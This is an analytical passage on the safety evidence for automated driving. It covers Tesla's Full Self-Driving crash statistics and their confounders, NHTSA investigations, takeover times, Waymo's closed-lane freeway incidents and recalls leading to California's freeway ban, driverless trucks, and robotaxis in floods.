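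Drivers' choices about when to use the system are a bigger problem. Tesla acknowledges that these figures don't control for weather, time of day, congestion or the difficulty of the manoeuvres. Suppose that 10% of highway miles are difficult, because of conditions such as glare or roadworks, and that crashes are five times as frequent on those miles with or without the system. If people switch the system off for most of them, so that only 2% of the miles driven with it are difficult, its crash rate will appear 23% lower (1.08 ÷ 1.4 = 0.77) even if it prevents no crashes. That is about half of the advantage Tesla reports on highways.

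So supervised driving may well be safer than manual driving in the same cars, but the true difference is probably smaller than 49%. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. From 2024 to 2025, the rate of major collisions under supervised driving fell by 40% to 43% on each type of non-highway road and rose by 17% on highways, though chance could explain the rise.

Waymo's record suggests that a driverless car can have far fewer serious crashes than a supervised Tesla. Airbags in Waymo's cars went off about 0.05 times per million miles, while supervised Teslas had 0.34 major collisions per million miles off the highway. The real gap could be considerably smaller, because the two fleets drive in different places and Tesla's count includes crashes that triggered other restraints, such as seat-belt tensioners, but not airbags.

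### The comparison with the average American driver

Tesla's advertising uses a weaker comparison. In November 2025 the company claimed "7x fewer major collisions" than the US average. Senator Markey's office (2026) objected that this compares Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, which include milder crashes. The average US car is also more than 12 years old and lacks many of a new Tesla's safety features. On highways, Tesla reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving and 5 million in its manually driven cars with active safety features. Koopman points out that this is a ratio of only 1.8.

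The separate US averages for highways and other roads aren't independent measurements either. Tesla says the federal sources don't divide roads the same way, so it applied the proportions from its own manually driven cars to the national figure.

Later reports have the same problem with the mix of roads that Goodall described. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion supervised miles in North America, or one per 5.3 million miles. Teslarati gives one per 2.2 million miles for manual driving with active safety features, and says the figures cover all types of road over 12 months. The apparent 59% reduction therefore comes partly from driving more on highways.

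The mix of roads can also make the system look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) puts the non-highway share of supervised miles at 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. If the crash rate on each kind of road stayed at its 2025 level, that shift would raise the overall rate by about 7%.

### Federal crash reports without the miles

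The Standing General Order provides a separate count. According to Anderson's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes*, carmakers must report a crash if a driver-assistance system was on within about 30 seconds of the impact and the crash was serious enough, for example because an airbag went off or the car hit a pedestrian. At 65 mph a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so this rule includes some crashes that had little to do with the system. Tesla's five-second rule instead misses some crashes that the system contributed to.

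Tesla reported 207 such crashes in May 2026 and a record 236 in July, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). The company accounts for roughly 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). But Lambert believes that Tesla's systems cover more miles than any other carmaker's. Owners drove 4.25 billion miles with Full Self-Driving in 2025 and another billion in the first 50 days of 2026, a daily rate about 70% higher. The rise in crashes may only reflect this extra driving.

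The reports could still show which conditions cause problems for these systems, but Tesla withholds the description of nearly every crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota publish almost all of their descriptions. Senator Markey's office wants NHTSA to make companies report mileage, road type and operating conditions too.

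### Insurance claims, police reports and automatic braking

In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation (Level 2), using insurance and police records, which don't depend on the carmaker's own count. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those the cars' other safety features already prevented. IIHS classes such systems as convenience features rather than safety features.

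Partial automation may still have a small benefit that would be hard to find in claims data. With the road mix Goodall used, freeways account for about 16% of crashes. If people use the system for half of their freeway miles and it prevents a quarter of the crashes on those miles, their total crashes fall by only 2%.

Automatic emergency braking has a much clearer record. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2017 that cars with forward-collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead half as often as the same models without them, according to police reports. In 2025, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA found a 49% reduction across models from 2015 to 2023, with the newest cars doing slightly better than the oldest. The reduction applies only to this type of crash, but the feature works on every kind of road. Emergency braking also doesn't give drivers a reason to stop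 paying attention, as systems that take over the routine driving do.

Tesla's data show a similar pattern. Among manually driven Teslas, those with active safety features had 49% to 67% fewer major collisions per mile than those without, depending on the type of road. The cars without these features are mostly early models, so age and ownership may explain part of the difference.

### Sun glare, fog and dust

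When a system can't see properly, a supervising driver can compensate only if the driver or the system detects the problem. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, and Full Self-Driving now relies on cameras alone. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

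By then the agency had identified nine crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In other crashes, which Tesla's replies revealed, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had begun work on better detection of poor visibility in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

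We can't tell from the nine crashes whether people would do better in glare, fog and dust, because we don't know how many miles were driven in those conditions. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led the company to report too few crashes. But the crashes do reveal a weakness in how the driver and the system work together. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they needed to act.

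The letter asks for the distances at which the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". It excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can handle, so the investigation provides no evidence of how the system performs in those conditions.

### Rail crossings

Another investigation concerns traffic violations with Full Self-Driving switched on. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists reports of cars driving through red lights, entering the wrong side of the road and making similar errors: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports under the Standing General Order and four media reports. The agency explicitly included violations at rail crossings, which Senator Markey's office had asked it to investigate, but it doesn't say how many of the reports involved a rail crossing.

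The problem may have outlasted several software updates. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a near miss in August 2026, when a driver reported that a Tesla with the latest version failed to stop at an active rail crossing and almost hit a train. One driver's account can't show how often this happens. But crossings are a poor place to rely on a driver to intervene, because the driver may have only a second or two between realising that the car won't stop and reaching the track. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, for each alleged crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time.

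### Level 3 in motorway traffic jams

Level 3 systems are meant to solve this problem by giving the human time to take over. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, was the first international rule to permit them. It initially allowed speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), without lane changes, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. From 2023 it allowed speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph) and automated lane changes. Manufacturers must define the weather and other conditions in which their system works, and the car must detect when it is about to leave them.

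A motorway traffic jam is an easy place to start automating driving. Nobody is crossing or coming the other way, and the vehicle ahead shows where the lane goes. Sensors also need less range at low speed. With the dry-road grip and half-second reaction time assumed earlier, an automated car needs about 29 metres to stop from 60 km/h, compared with 113 metres from 130 km/h. If the human doesn't take over when asked, the car can stop in its lane, which is much less dangerous when the traffic behind is crawling.

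Honda leased 100 cars with such a system in Japan in 2021. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024. Both were limited to 60 km/h. California allowed Drive Pilot only in daylight and up to 40 mph. Mercedes later raised Drive Pilot's limit in Germany to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle.

These systems have not sold well. In January 2026 Mercedes said it would leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, and BMW was reportedly dropping its system from the revised 7 Series. Development has continued in China, where regulators approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, one of them for congested traffic at up to 50 km/h.

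Neither Mercedes nor BMW has published a crash rate for its system, and any record would be short because few cars have these systems and they work only in narrow conditions. There is also no good benchmark for human drivers in traffic jams. It is plausible that Level 3 is safer than a human driver in a traffic jam, but this is untested.

### How long people take to resume driving

Under the UN rule, a car that signals its driver to take over must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. It covers 167 metres in that time at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, so at higher speeds it has to anticipate situations it can't handle from much farther away.

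Experiments suggest that ten seconds is enough for most people to take over, but not for everyone. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies staged emergencies, which make people hurry. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) let 26 people in a motorway simulator take over at their own pace. The median was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, but the slowest took almost 26 seconds.

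A driver who takes the wheel back from an automated system may not be in full control right away. In *"Take over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

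A Level 2 system is not required to warn its driver. At 65 mph, a car travels about 260 feet in the 2.7 seconds drivers take on average to respond. An alert immediately before impact, as in the crashes NHTSA is investigating, therefore comes too late to help, and avoiding a crash depends on the driver already paying attention.

Tesla offers some evidence that its drivers stay attentive. Its cabin cameras detected 67% fewer signs of fatigue per highway mile with Full Self-Driving on than in manual driving, though the difference may reflect when, or on which trips, tired people use the system. Of 513 million lane changes, only 2.5% came within seven seconds after the car warned the driver about inattention, but that is still about 13 million.

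## Driverless cars and trucks on freeways

A driverless car has no human driver to take over, so on a freeway it must handle every problem itself, often at 65 mph. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 and has since suspended freeway service twice, both times after its cars drove into lanes closed for construction. Nobody reported a collision or an injury in any of those incidents. Waymo has not published a freeway crash rate, so it is unknown whether its cars are safer than human drivers there.

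### Simpler traffic at higher speeds

Freeways have no cross traffic or pedestrians, which makes them easier for both software and humans but also removes the situations where Waymo's advantage is greatest. On surface streets, its cars have 96% fewer intersection injury crashes than human drivers and 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. Most freeway crashes are rear-end or sideways collisions, which Waymo reduces by 48% and 82% on surface streets. If those reductions carried over to freeways, and injury crashes there were split evenly between the two types, Waymo's rate ratio would be 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.35. This is only a rough guess, but it is a reason not to assume that the 0.18 ratio from city streets would hold on freeways.

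Speed is the main difficulty on freeways. With the dry-road grip and half-second reaction time assumed earlier, an automated car needs 249 feet to stop from 65 mph, compared with about 48 feet from 25 mph. It therefore has to recognise a cone or a stalled truck from much farther away, and at 65 mph it would cover those 249 feet in under three seconds. It would also hit an obstacle with almost seven times as much energy at 65 mph as at 25 mph.

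Stopping in the lane is also more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street. A robotaxi that stops in a city lane because it can't handle a situation mostly causes a traffic jam. On a freeway, a driver approaching from behind at 65 mph who looks at a phone for four seconds travels about 380 feet, which is more than an attentive driver needs to stop. A minimal risk manoeuvre should end on the shoulder, but some freeways have a narrow shoulder or none, and construction crews often close shoulders.

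Closures combine these problems because they are rare per mile, can appear overnight, and contradict the car's map. They can also be sparsely marked. Where the speed limit is 65 mph, the US federal manual on road signs and markings allows cones along a closed lane to be up to 130 feet apart. A human driver treats a line of cones as a barrier, but software that judges only whether there is room to drive would find each gap wide enough for several cars.

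### The first closed-lane entries and the May pause

Freeway rides started in November 2025, as James reported in *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time* (2025). The trouble began the following spring. Waymo's account of it is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company had to file because it was recalling its software. (A recall of this kind is a formal declaration of a safety defect. The cars get an update and don't go back to a dealer.)

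Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on 11 April 2026, and five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who said the car "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police.

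Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. By 21 May it had suspended freeway rides in all four areas where it was offering them (San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami), according to *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026).

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. The second failure is a planning error, like those that made Autoware crash in simulation even with perfect knowledge of the traffic around it. Better sensors wouldn't fix it, because the software can detect every cone and still rate driving between two of them as the lesser risk.

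Waymo's remedy included new software that was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car down if it seemed to be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to find planned closures in advance and allow more remote assistance for a car that had entered one. Slowing down is a sensible backup when a car enters a zone anyway, because from 35 mph an automated car can stop in about 84 feet, a third of the distance it needs from 65 mph.

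Every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. According to the recall report, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July. Both dates could be correct if the June driving did not include the public, but the recall report doesn't specify whether it did.

### Highway 101, a police traffic break and the state order

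The new software did not solve the problem. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) attributes that date to a spokesperson for California's DMV, but some other reports imply a later one.

The next day a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back from a hazard ahead. Drivers can normally pass a slow vehicle, but during a traffic break they are supposed to stay behind the police. The Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in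 front of it to make it slow down.

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It became public on 17 November, and Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only other places it then offered them. The order overrides Waymo's stated operational design domain in California, which includes freeways.

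On 19 November, two days after announcing that pause, Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). It lists eight entries from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. The second recall filed that day concerns police directing traffic by hand.

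| Date in 2026 | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes closed with cones |

If the DMV's date is right, the three cars on Highway 101 are among the eight in the fourth row. The last row is the most worrying. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars drove into closed lanes three days later.

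Waymo had no final fix at the end of November, and its interim remedy was to stop all driverless freeway driving. Its cars still drove on surface streets, and it still tested on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. As of early December 2026, Waymo was adding no driverless freeway miles to its record, and neither the company nor the DMV had given a date for driverless freeway service to resume.

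### What near misses can show

The absence of any collision in 24 entries is less reassuring than it sounds. The number of crashes to expect is

crashes = entries into closed lanes × share of entries that end in a crash

and 24 entries are too few to show that the share is small. If 12% of entries ended in a crash, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 24.

Even that calculation treats the 24 entries as independent, and they probably weren't. Fifteen happened on three days, perhaps because several cars met the same closure, so all 24 fell on at most 12 days. If each day counts as a single event, as many as 22% of events could end in a crash and there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no crashes.

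Clusters like these are characteristic of automated fleets because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place until someone notices and stops them. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, most of the drivers behind don't. A working fix reaches the whole fleet within days, but Waymo hasn't yet found one.

Near misses are most useful for finding out how a system fails. A crash count of zero would not have shown that Waymo's software could rank a closed lane below other hazards. Near misses are also good evidence of whether a repair worked, because they show whether the same failure recurs.

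Reports of Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes can't show whether the cars do this more often than human drivers. People also drive into closed lanes, especially at night or when drunk, but usually nobody files a report unless they hit something. Waymo has recordings from every car and must tell the regulator about a safety defect. A comparison would need Waymo's freeway mileage and the number of times human drivers enter closed lanes per million freeway miles, counted as thoroughly as Waymo's cases.

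Without the mileage, it is also impossible to tell whether the June update helped. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet was larger in the autumn and had added Austin's freeways, so the rate per mile may well have fallen, though clearly not to an acceptable level.

### The regulator's case and the company's

The DMV based its order on repeated incidents. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, its spokesperson called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". The spokesperson said the November entries came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Before it lifts the order, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency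 vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that its overall record is good. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. After its cars entered construction zones in the spring, it had described those zones as "an area of improvement", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo paused service outside California to "evaluate our performance", although no regulator there had ordered it to, Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

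The overall record doesn't answer the DMV's objection. Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets only, and even a good average on freeways could hide a serious danger in closures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of freeway miles run through or beside a closure. A fleet has 0.18 times the average human crash rate on the other 99% and 10 times that rate near closures. Its overall ratio is

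0.99 × 0.18 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.28

so it would truthfully report 72% fewer crashes than human drivers while being very dangerous to road workers. The workers also bear the risk without having chosen the ride.

The word "isolated" is hard to defend after 24 entries and two attempted repairs. On the evidence available in November, the DMV was right to act before anyone was hit, particularly since a worker on foot has little protection from a car at freeway speed. But the order isn't evidence that Waymo's cars crash more often than human drivers do on freeways, and the DMV hasn't said that they do.

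The order can also make passengers less safe, depending on how they travel instead. Someone in Phoenix who takes a Waymo along surface streets is probably at no greater risk per mile than a person driving on the freeway. Waymo has 0.56 injury crashes per million miles on those streets, and human drivers have about 0.7 on the city's freeways, although unreported crashes may be handled differently in the two figures. Someone who goes back to driving themselves on surface streets is at greater risk, because the human crash rate there is much higher.

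In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said matching human drivers is only a starting point and that an expanding service has "gotta be magnitudes safer". He also raised the problem of Waymo's constantly changing software. These changes matter more on freeways than in cities, because Waymo has driven fewer miles there and has changed the relevant software at least twice in 2026.

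### How many freeway miles a comparison needs

Waymo says it leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers because its cars have driven too few miles on them. The number of miles needed depends on how often humans crash on freeways and how much safer Waymo's cars are there.

The simplest case is a fleet with no injury crashes at all. If human drivers have b injury crashes per million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as they are would get through m million miles without one with a probability of

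e^(−b × m)

To rule out luck at the standard used earlier for fatal crashes, this probability must be below 2.5%, so b × m, the number of injury crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, must be at least 3.7. That takes 5.3 million miles at the human freeway rate in Phoenix, 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, and 1.5 million miles at Atlanta's rate of 2.4.

A real fleet will have some crashes, often because another driver runs into it, and it then needs more miles to show that its crash rate is below the human one. The table gives the distance at which a fleet would have at least an 80% chance of showing this. The second column gives the number of injury crashes human drivers would have over that distance.

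| True rate ratio | Human crashes over the same distance | Miles needed at Phoenix's rate | Miles needed at Atlanta's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (Waymo's on surface streets) | 7.2 | 10 million | 3 million |
| 0.35 (rough guess for freeways) | 13.1 | 19 million | 5 million |
| 0.5 | 24.7 | 35 million | 10 million |
| 0.8 | 185 | 264 million | 77 million |

For example, at a ratio of 0.18, the fleet would have about 1.3 injury crashes where humans would have 7.2. It could have up to two and still pass the test.

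The distance in the first row is only 1% to 4% of the 271.3 million driverless miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. If its cars do as well on freeways as they do in cities, Waymo could already have enough freeway miles to show it, or could reach that point within months of resuming service. A small advantage would take far longer to establish. Waymo could remove the need to guess by publishing its freeway miles and crashes separately, though the result might still be inconclusive.

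Freeways have about 0.59 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 630 million freeway miles without a fatal crash to show that it was less deadly than human drivers. This calculation assumes that crashes are independent, so it underestimates the miles needed if a single flaw can send several cars into the same closure.

### Driverless trucks

Freight companies are interested in automating freeway driving because trucks spend most of their miles on freeways. The usual plan is for a driverless truck to run between terminals close to freeway ramps, with human drivers handling the local streets. The driverless truck then encounters almost no intersections or pedestrians, but its developer can't build up a safety record on slow streets first, as Waymo did.

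A loaded truck brakes less well than a car and may weigh 80,000 pounds, about twenty times as much. If it brakes on a dry road as a car does on a wet one, with the grip of 0.5 used earlier, an automated truck needs about 330 feet to stop from 65 mph and a human-driven one about 425. A stopped truck is also a bigger obstacle. US rules require the driver to set out warning triangles behind it, which a truck with nobody on board can't do.

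Aurora, an American developer, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which makes the trucks. The observer wasn't there to drive, and Aurora kept counting the miles as driverless, but a person in that seat could intervene, so those miles are weaker evidence than miles with an empty cab. The company started with daytime runs, added night driving that summer and planned to add rain later. Its competitor Kodiak began with trucks carrying sand on private roads in the oilfields of West Texas, so its early record is little evidence of how its trucks perform on freeways.

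By October 2025, Aurora had reported more than 100,000 driverless miles with no collisions that it blamed on its system. The total has presumably grown since, but 100,000 miles is too short a distance to show much about safety. If human truck drivers had one injury crash per million miles on the same roads, a fleet would have to drive 3.7 million miles without an injury crash to rule out luck. Aurora's claim also excludes collisions that it blames on others, while human crash rates include them.

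Until a company has driven enough miles to measure its vehicle's safety, it has to rely on a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. The company breaks a broad claim, such as that the truck can handle the failure of any one part, into narrower claims and supports each with tests, simulations or road data. Aurora completed a safety case for its Dallas–Houston route before it took the driver out, and has published the framework.

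A safety case can be good evidence about known dangers, including some too rare to appear in a short crash record. A company can stage a missing sensor or a burst tyre on a track as often as necessary. But a safety case covers only the hazards on its list, and the company writes that list and usually judges the evidence too. Waymo had driven on freeways for years before it offered freeway rides to passengers, and it still had to recall its software because of problems with closed lanes. Trucks that run at night will encounter many closed lanes, because road crews often close them when traffic is light.

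There seems to be no independent comparison of driverless and human-driven trucks like the insurance institute's study of Waymo. Such a study would need to use human-driven heavy trucks on the same freeways at the same times as its benchmark, rather than the average motorist, because truck drivers are professionals with limits on their working hours. Comparing a new driverless truck with the average truck on the road would also credit the software with any safety benefit from newer brakes.

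California's new rules for heavy driverless trucks may eventually supply some of the data. They require companies to report miles travelled, collisions, hard braking, system failures and vehicles that get stuck, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. They also let the DMV limit a fleet's size, its speed, and where or in what weather it drives. The California DMV says a truck's route must be efficient and geographically logical, with stops only to comply with the law, for safety or for servicing. The reported miles and collisions would be enough to calculate a crash rate, but a freeway rate would also require companies to report freeway miles separately.

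## Service areas and weather limits: floods, snow and untried roads

California's new truck rules let the state restrict the weather in which a driverless fleet operates. Robotaxi companies in the United States largely decide this themselves, and they also choose which streets to serve. Their choices are indirect evidence about safety, because a company tends to keep its cars out of conditions it doesn't trust them to handle. But it may also avoid a district because few customers live there, so leaving a district out doesn't prove that the cars would struggle there.

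### How Waymo opened Denver

Waymo's cars arrived in Denver in September 2025 and began collecting three-dimensional data on the city's streets. In the testing that followed, some cars had a paid employee in the driver's seat, some carried only passengers, and some were empty (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*). In July 2026, Waymo said driverless rides would start "in a matter of weeks" (Metzger, 2026, *No-mo drivers*).

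Waymo's Denver service opened on 1 September with dozens of cars and an area of 60 square miles, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Waymo chose the area, which covers most of the city, and admitted selected riders first, then others in stages. Its Dallas service also began with limits, in February, and later opened to anyone with the app, according to Waymo (2026). Starting small limits the harm from an unexpected local problem. It also means any early crash figures for Denver will describe a few dozen cars on streets that Waymo picked.

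### What a detailed map adds

During testing, Waymo makes a three-dimensional map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. A car can match its lidar points to this map to find its position to within a few centimetres, which ordinary satellite navigation can't do. The map also includes things hidden from the sensors, such as a stop sign behind a parked truck.

Morteza Lahijanian, who develops algorithms for autonomous systems at the University of Colorado Boulder, wondered in The Denver Gazette's *Waymo's driverless cars will face big test in Denver* how the cars would read signs under snow. A map solves part of that problem because it shows where the signs and lanes are. But people on a snowy street tend to follow the tracks of earlier cars, which may not match the painted lanes, and the map doesn't show those tracks.

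The main weakness of any map is that it misses temporary changes. In May 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove past barricades into a street that was open only to pedestrians for an event, according to AJC's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026). A flooded street poses a similar problem because the map still shows an ordinary road.

### Who decides when the weather is too bad

Waymo includes all rain in its description of its operational design domain in California, but it has suspended its Bay Area service for rainstorms at least three times in the past year. The description sets the outer limit, and Waymo decides from day to day which conditions within it to drive in.

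US companies had the same discretion when an ice storm approached Atlanta in January 2026. Forecasters expected up to an inch of ice, and officials asked all drivers to stay off the roads. Waymo told AJC it would adjust its operations "accordingly". May Mobility, whose robotaxis had a standby operator on board, said that if it suspended service, it would wait until it believed it was "safe to resume".

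Official weather reports are often too coarse for such decisions. Waymo (2022) gives the example of a weather station at 3,553 feet on Mount Umunhum, south of San Francisco. Most Bay Area clouds are lower than that, so the station can't detect fog on the roads below. Waymo's cars therefore use their own sensors to estimate whether it is foggy or raining around them, and how heavily.

In the European Union, the limits are part of the vehicle's approval. Regulation 2022/1426 defines the operational design domain to include environmental restrictions and requires the vehicle to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre at the domain's boundary, TNW reports. This outside check before the cars go into service is a clear advantage over the American arrangement. Still, a legal limit works only if the car or its operator notices in time that conditions have crossed it, and they have very little time to do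 so in a flash flood.

### Cars in flood water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls the stretch "untraversable". The car slowed but drove in, and the flood swept it away, according to FOX 4's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Waymo suspended service in San Antonio and filed a recall ten days later.

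The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA (2026), the software could let a car slow down and then enter standing water on faster roads. The slowing suggests that the software had detected something unusual but treated the road as passable. If so, better detection alone wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA announced the recall in May. In the meantime, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). It also restricted driving when and where fast roads were more likely to flood.

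Despite these measures, another Waymo car drove onto a flooded road on 20 May, this time in Atlanta. The car was empty and stood there for about an hour. Footage showed the water almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Tolomia reports that Waymo said roads in Atlanta had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo uses official alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet, but they can't help when a street floods before an alert is issued.

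Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported a total of five cities, and a few days later Semafor reported six. KERA News' *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in Dallas amid weather, safety concerns* (2026) reported that the Dallas service was three months old and that Waymo said it was working on severe weather and freeway driving.

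People also drive into flood water, and some drown. Floods kill very roughly 100 people a year in the United States, and the National Weather Service says that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. That suggests around 50 such deaths a year in 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or one per 65 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 0.004 deaths over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's fleet had driven by June 2026. Nobody drowned in a Waymo car over that distance, but this doesn't show that Waymo handles floods better than people do, and the cars in San Antonio and Atlanta both happened to be empty. A fairer comparison would count every entry into deep water, but nobody records those for human drivers.

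### Why water depth is hard to judge

The danger of a flooded road depends largely on the water's depth, but a car's sensors mainly detect its surface. Muddy water hides the road from cameras. Lidar's infrared light mostly glances off a smooth surface or fades in the water, and radar waves hardly penetrate it. Water 5 cm deep can therefore look much like water 50 cm deep. People have the same difficulty and rely on clues, such as how much of the kerb is still visible or how far the water reaches up other cars' wheels. A detailed map could help, because the car could calculate the depth by subtracting the mapped height of the road from the height of the water, unless the flood has washed the road away.

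There is little room for error. A car begins to float when it displaces its own weight in water:

floating depth = ground clearance + mass ÷ (density of water × floor area)

A car that weighs 2,000 kg and has a floor area of 8 square metres, 15 cm above the road, floats in water 0.15 + 2,000 ÷ (1,000 × 8) = 0.40 metres deep, or about 16 inches. The formula treats the car as a watertight box, so a leaky one would need slightly deeper water. A current can push the car sideways well before it floats, because at 27.5 cm the water supports half of its weight, which halves the grip of its tyres.

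The depth can also change quickly. On a 3% downhill slope, a car in 10 cm of water will be in 40 cm after another 10 metres.

### Stopping at shallow water

On 18 November 2026, Waymo's cars caused trouble in San Francisco by stopping too readily for water on the road. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A witness said the car was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger who couldn't reach customer support spent an hour and a half in a Waymo car that pulled over about ten times.

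Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm and suspended service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Human drivers also had problems that morning. Firefighters rescued two people whose cars were stuck in flood water.

For a single car, stopping at shallow water is a much smaller mistake than driving into deep water, so the software should lean towards caution. But in a citywide flood, that caution can leave many cars blocking streets at once, possibly in the way of emergency vehicles. The stopped cars may also need remote assistance at the same time, and in February Waymo had only about 70 agents on duty worldwide.

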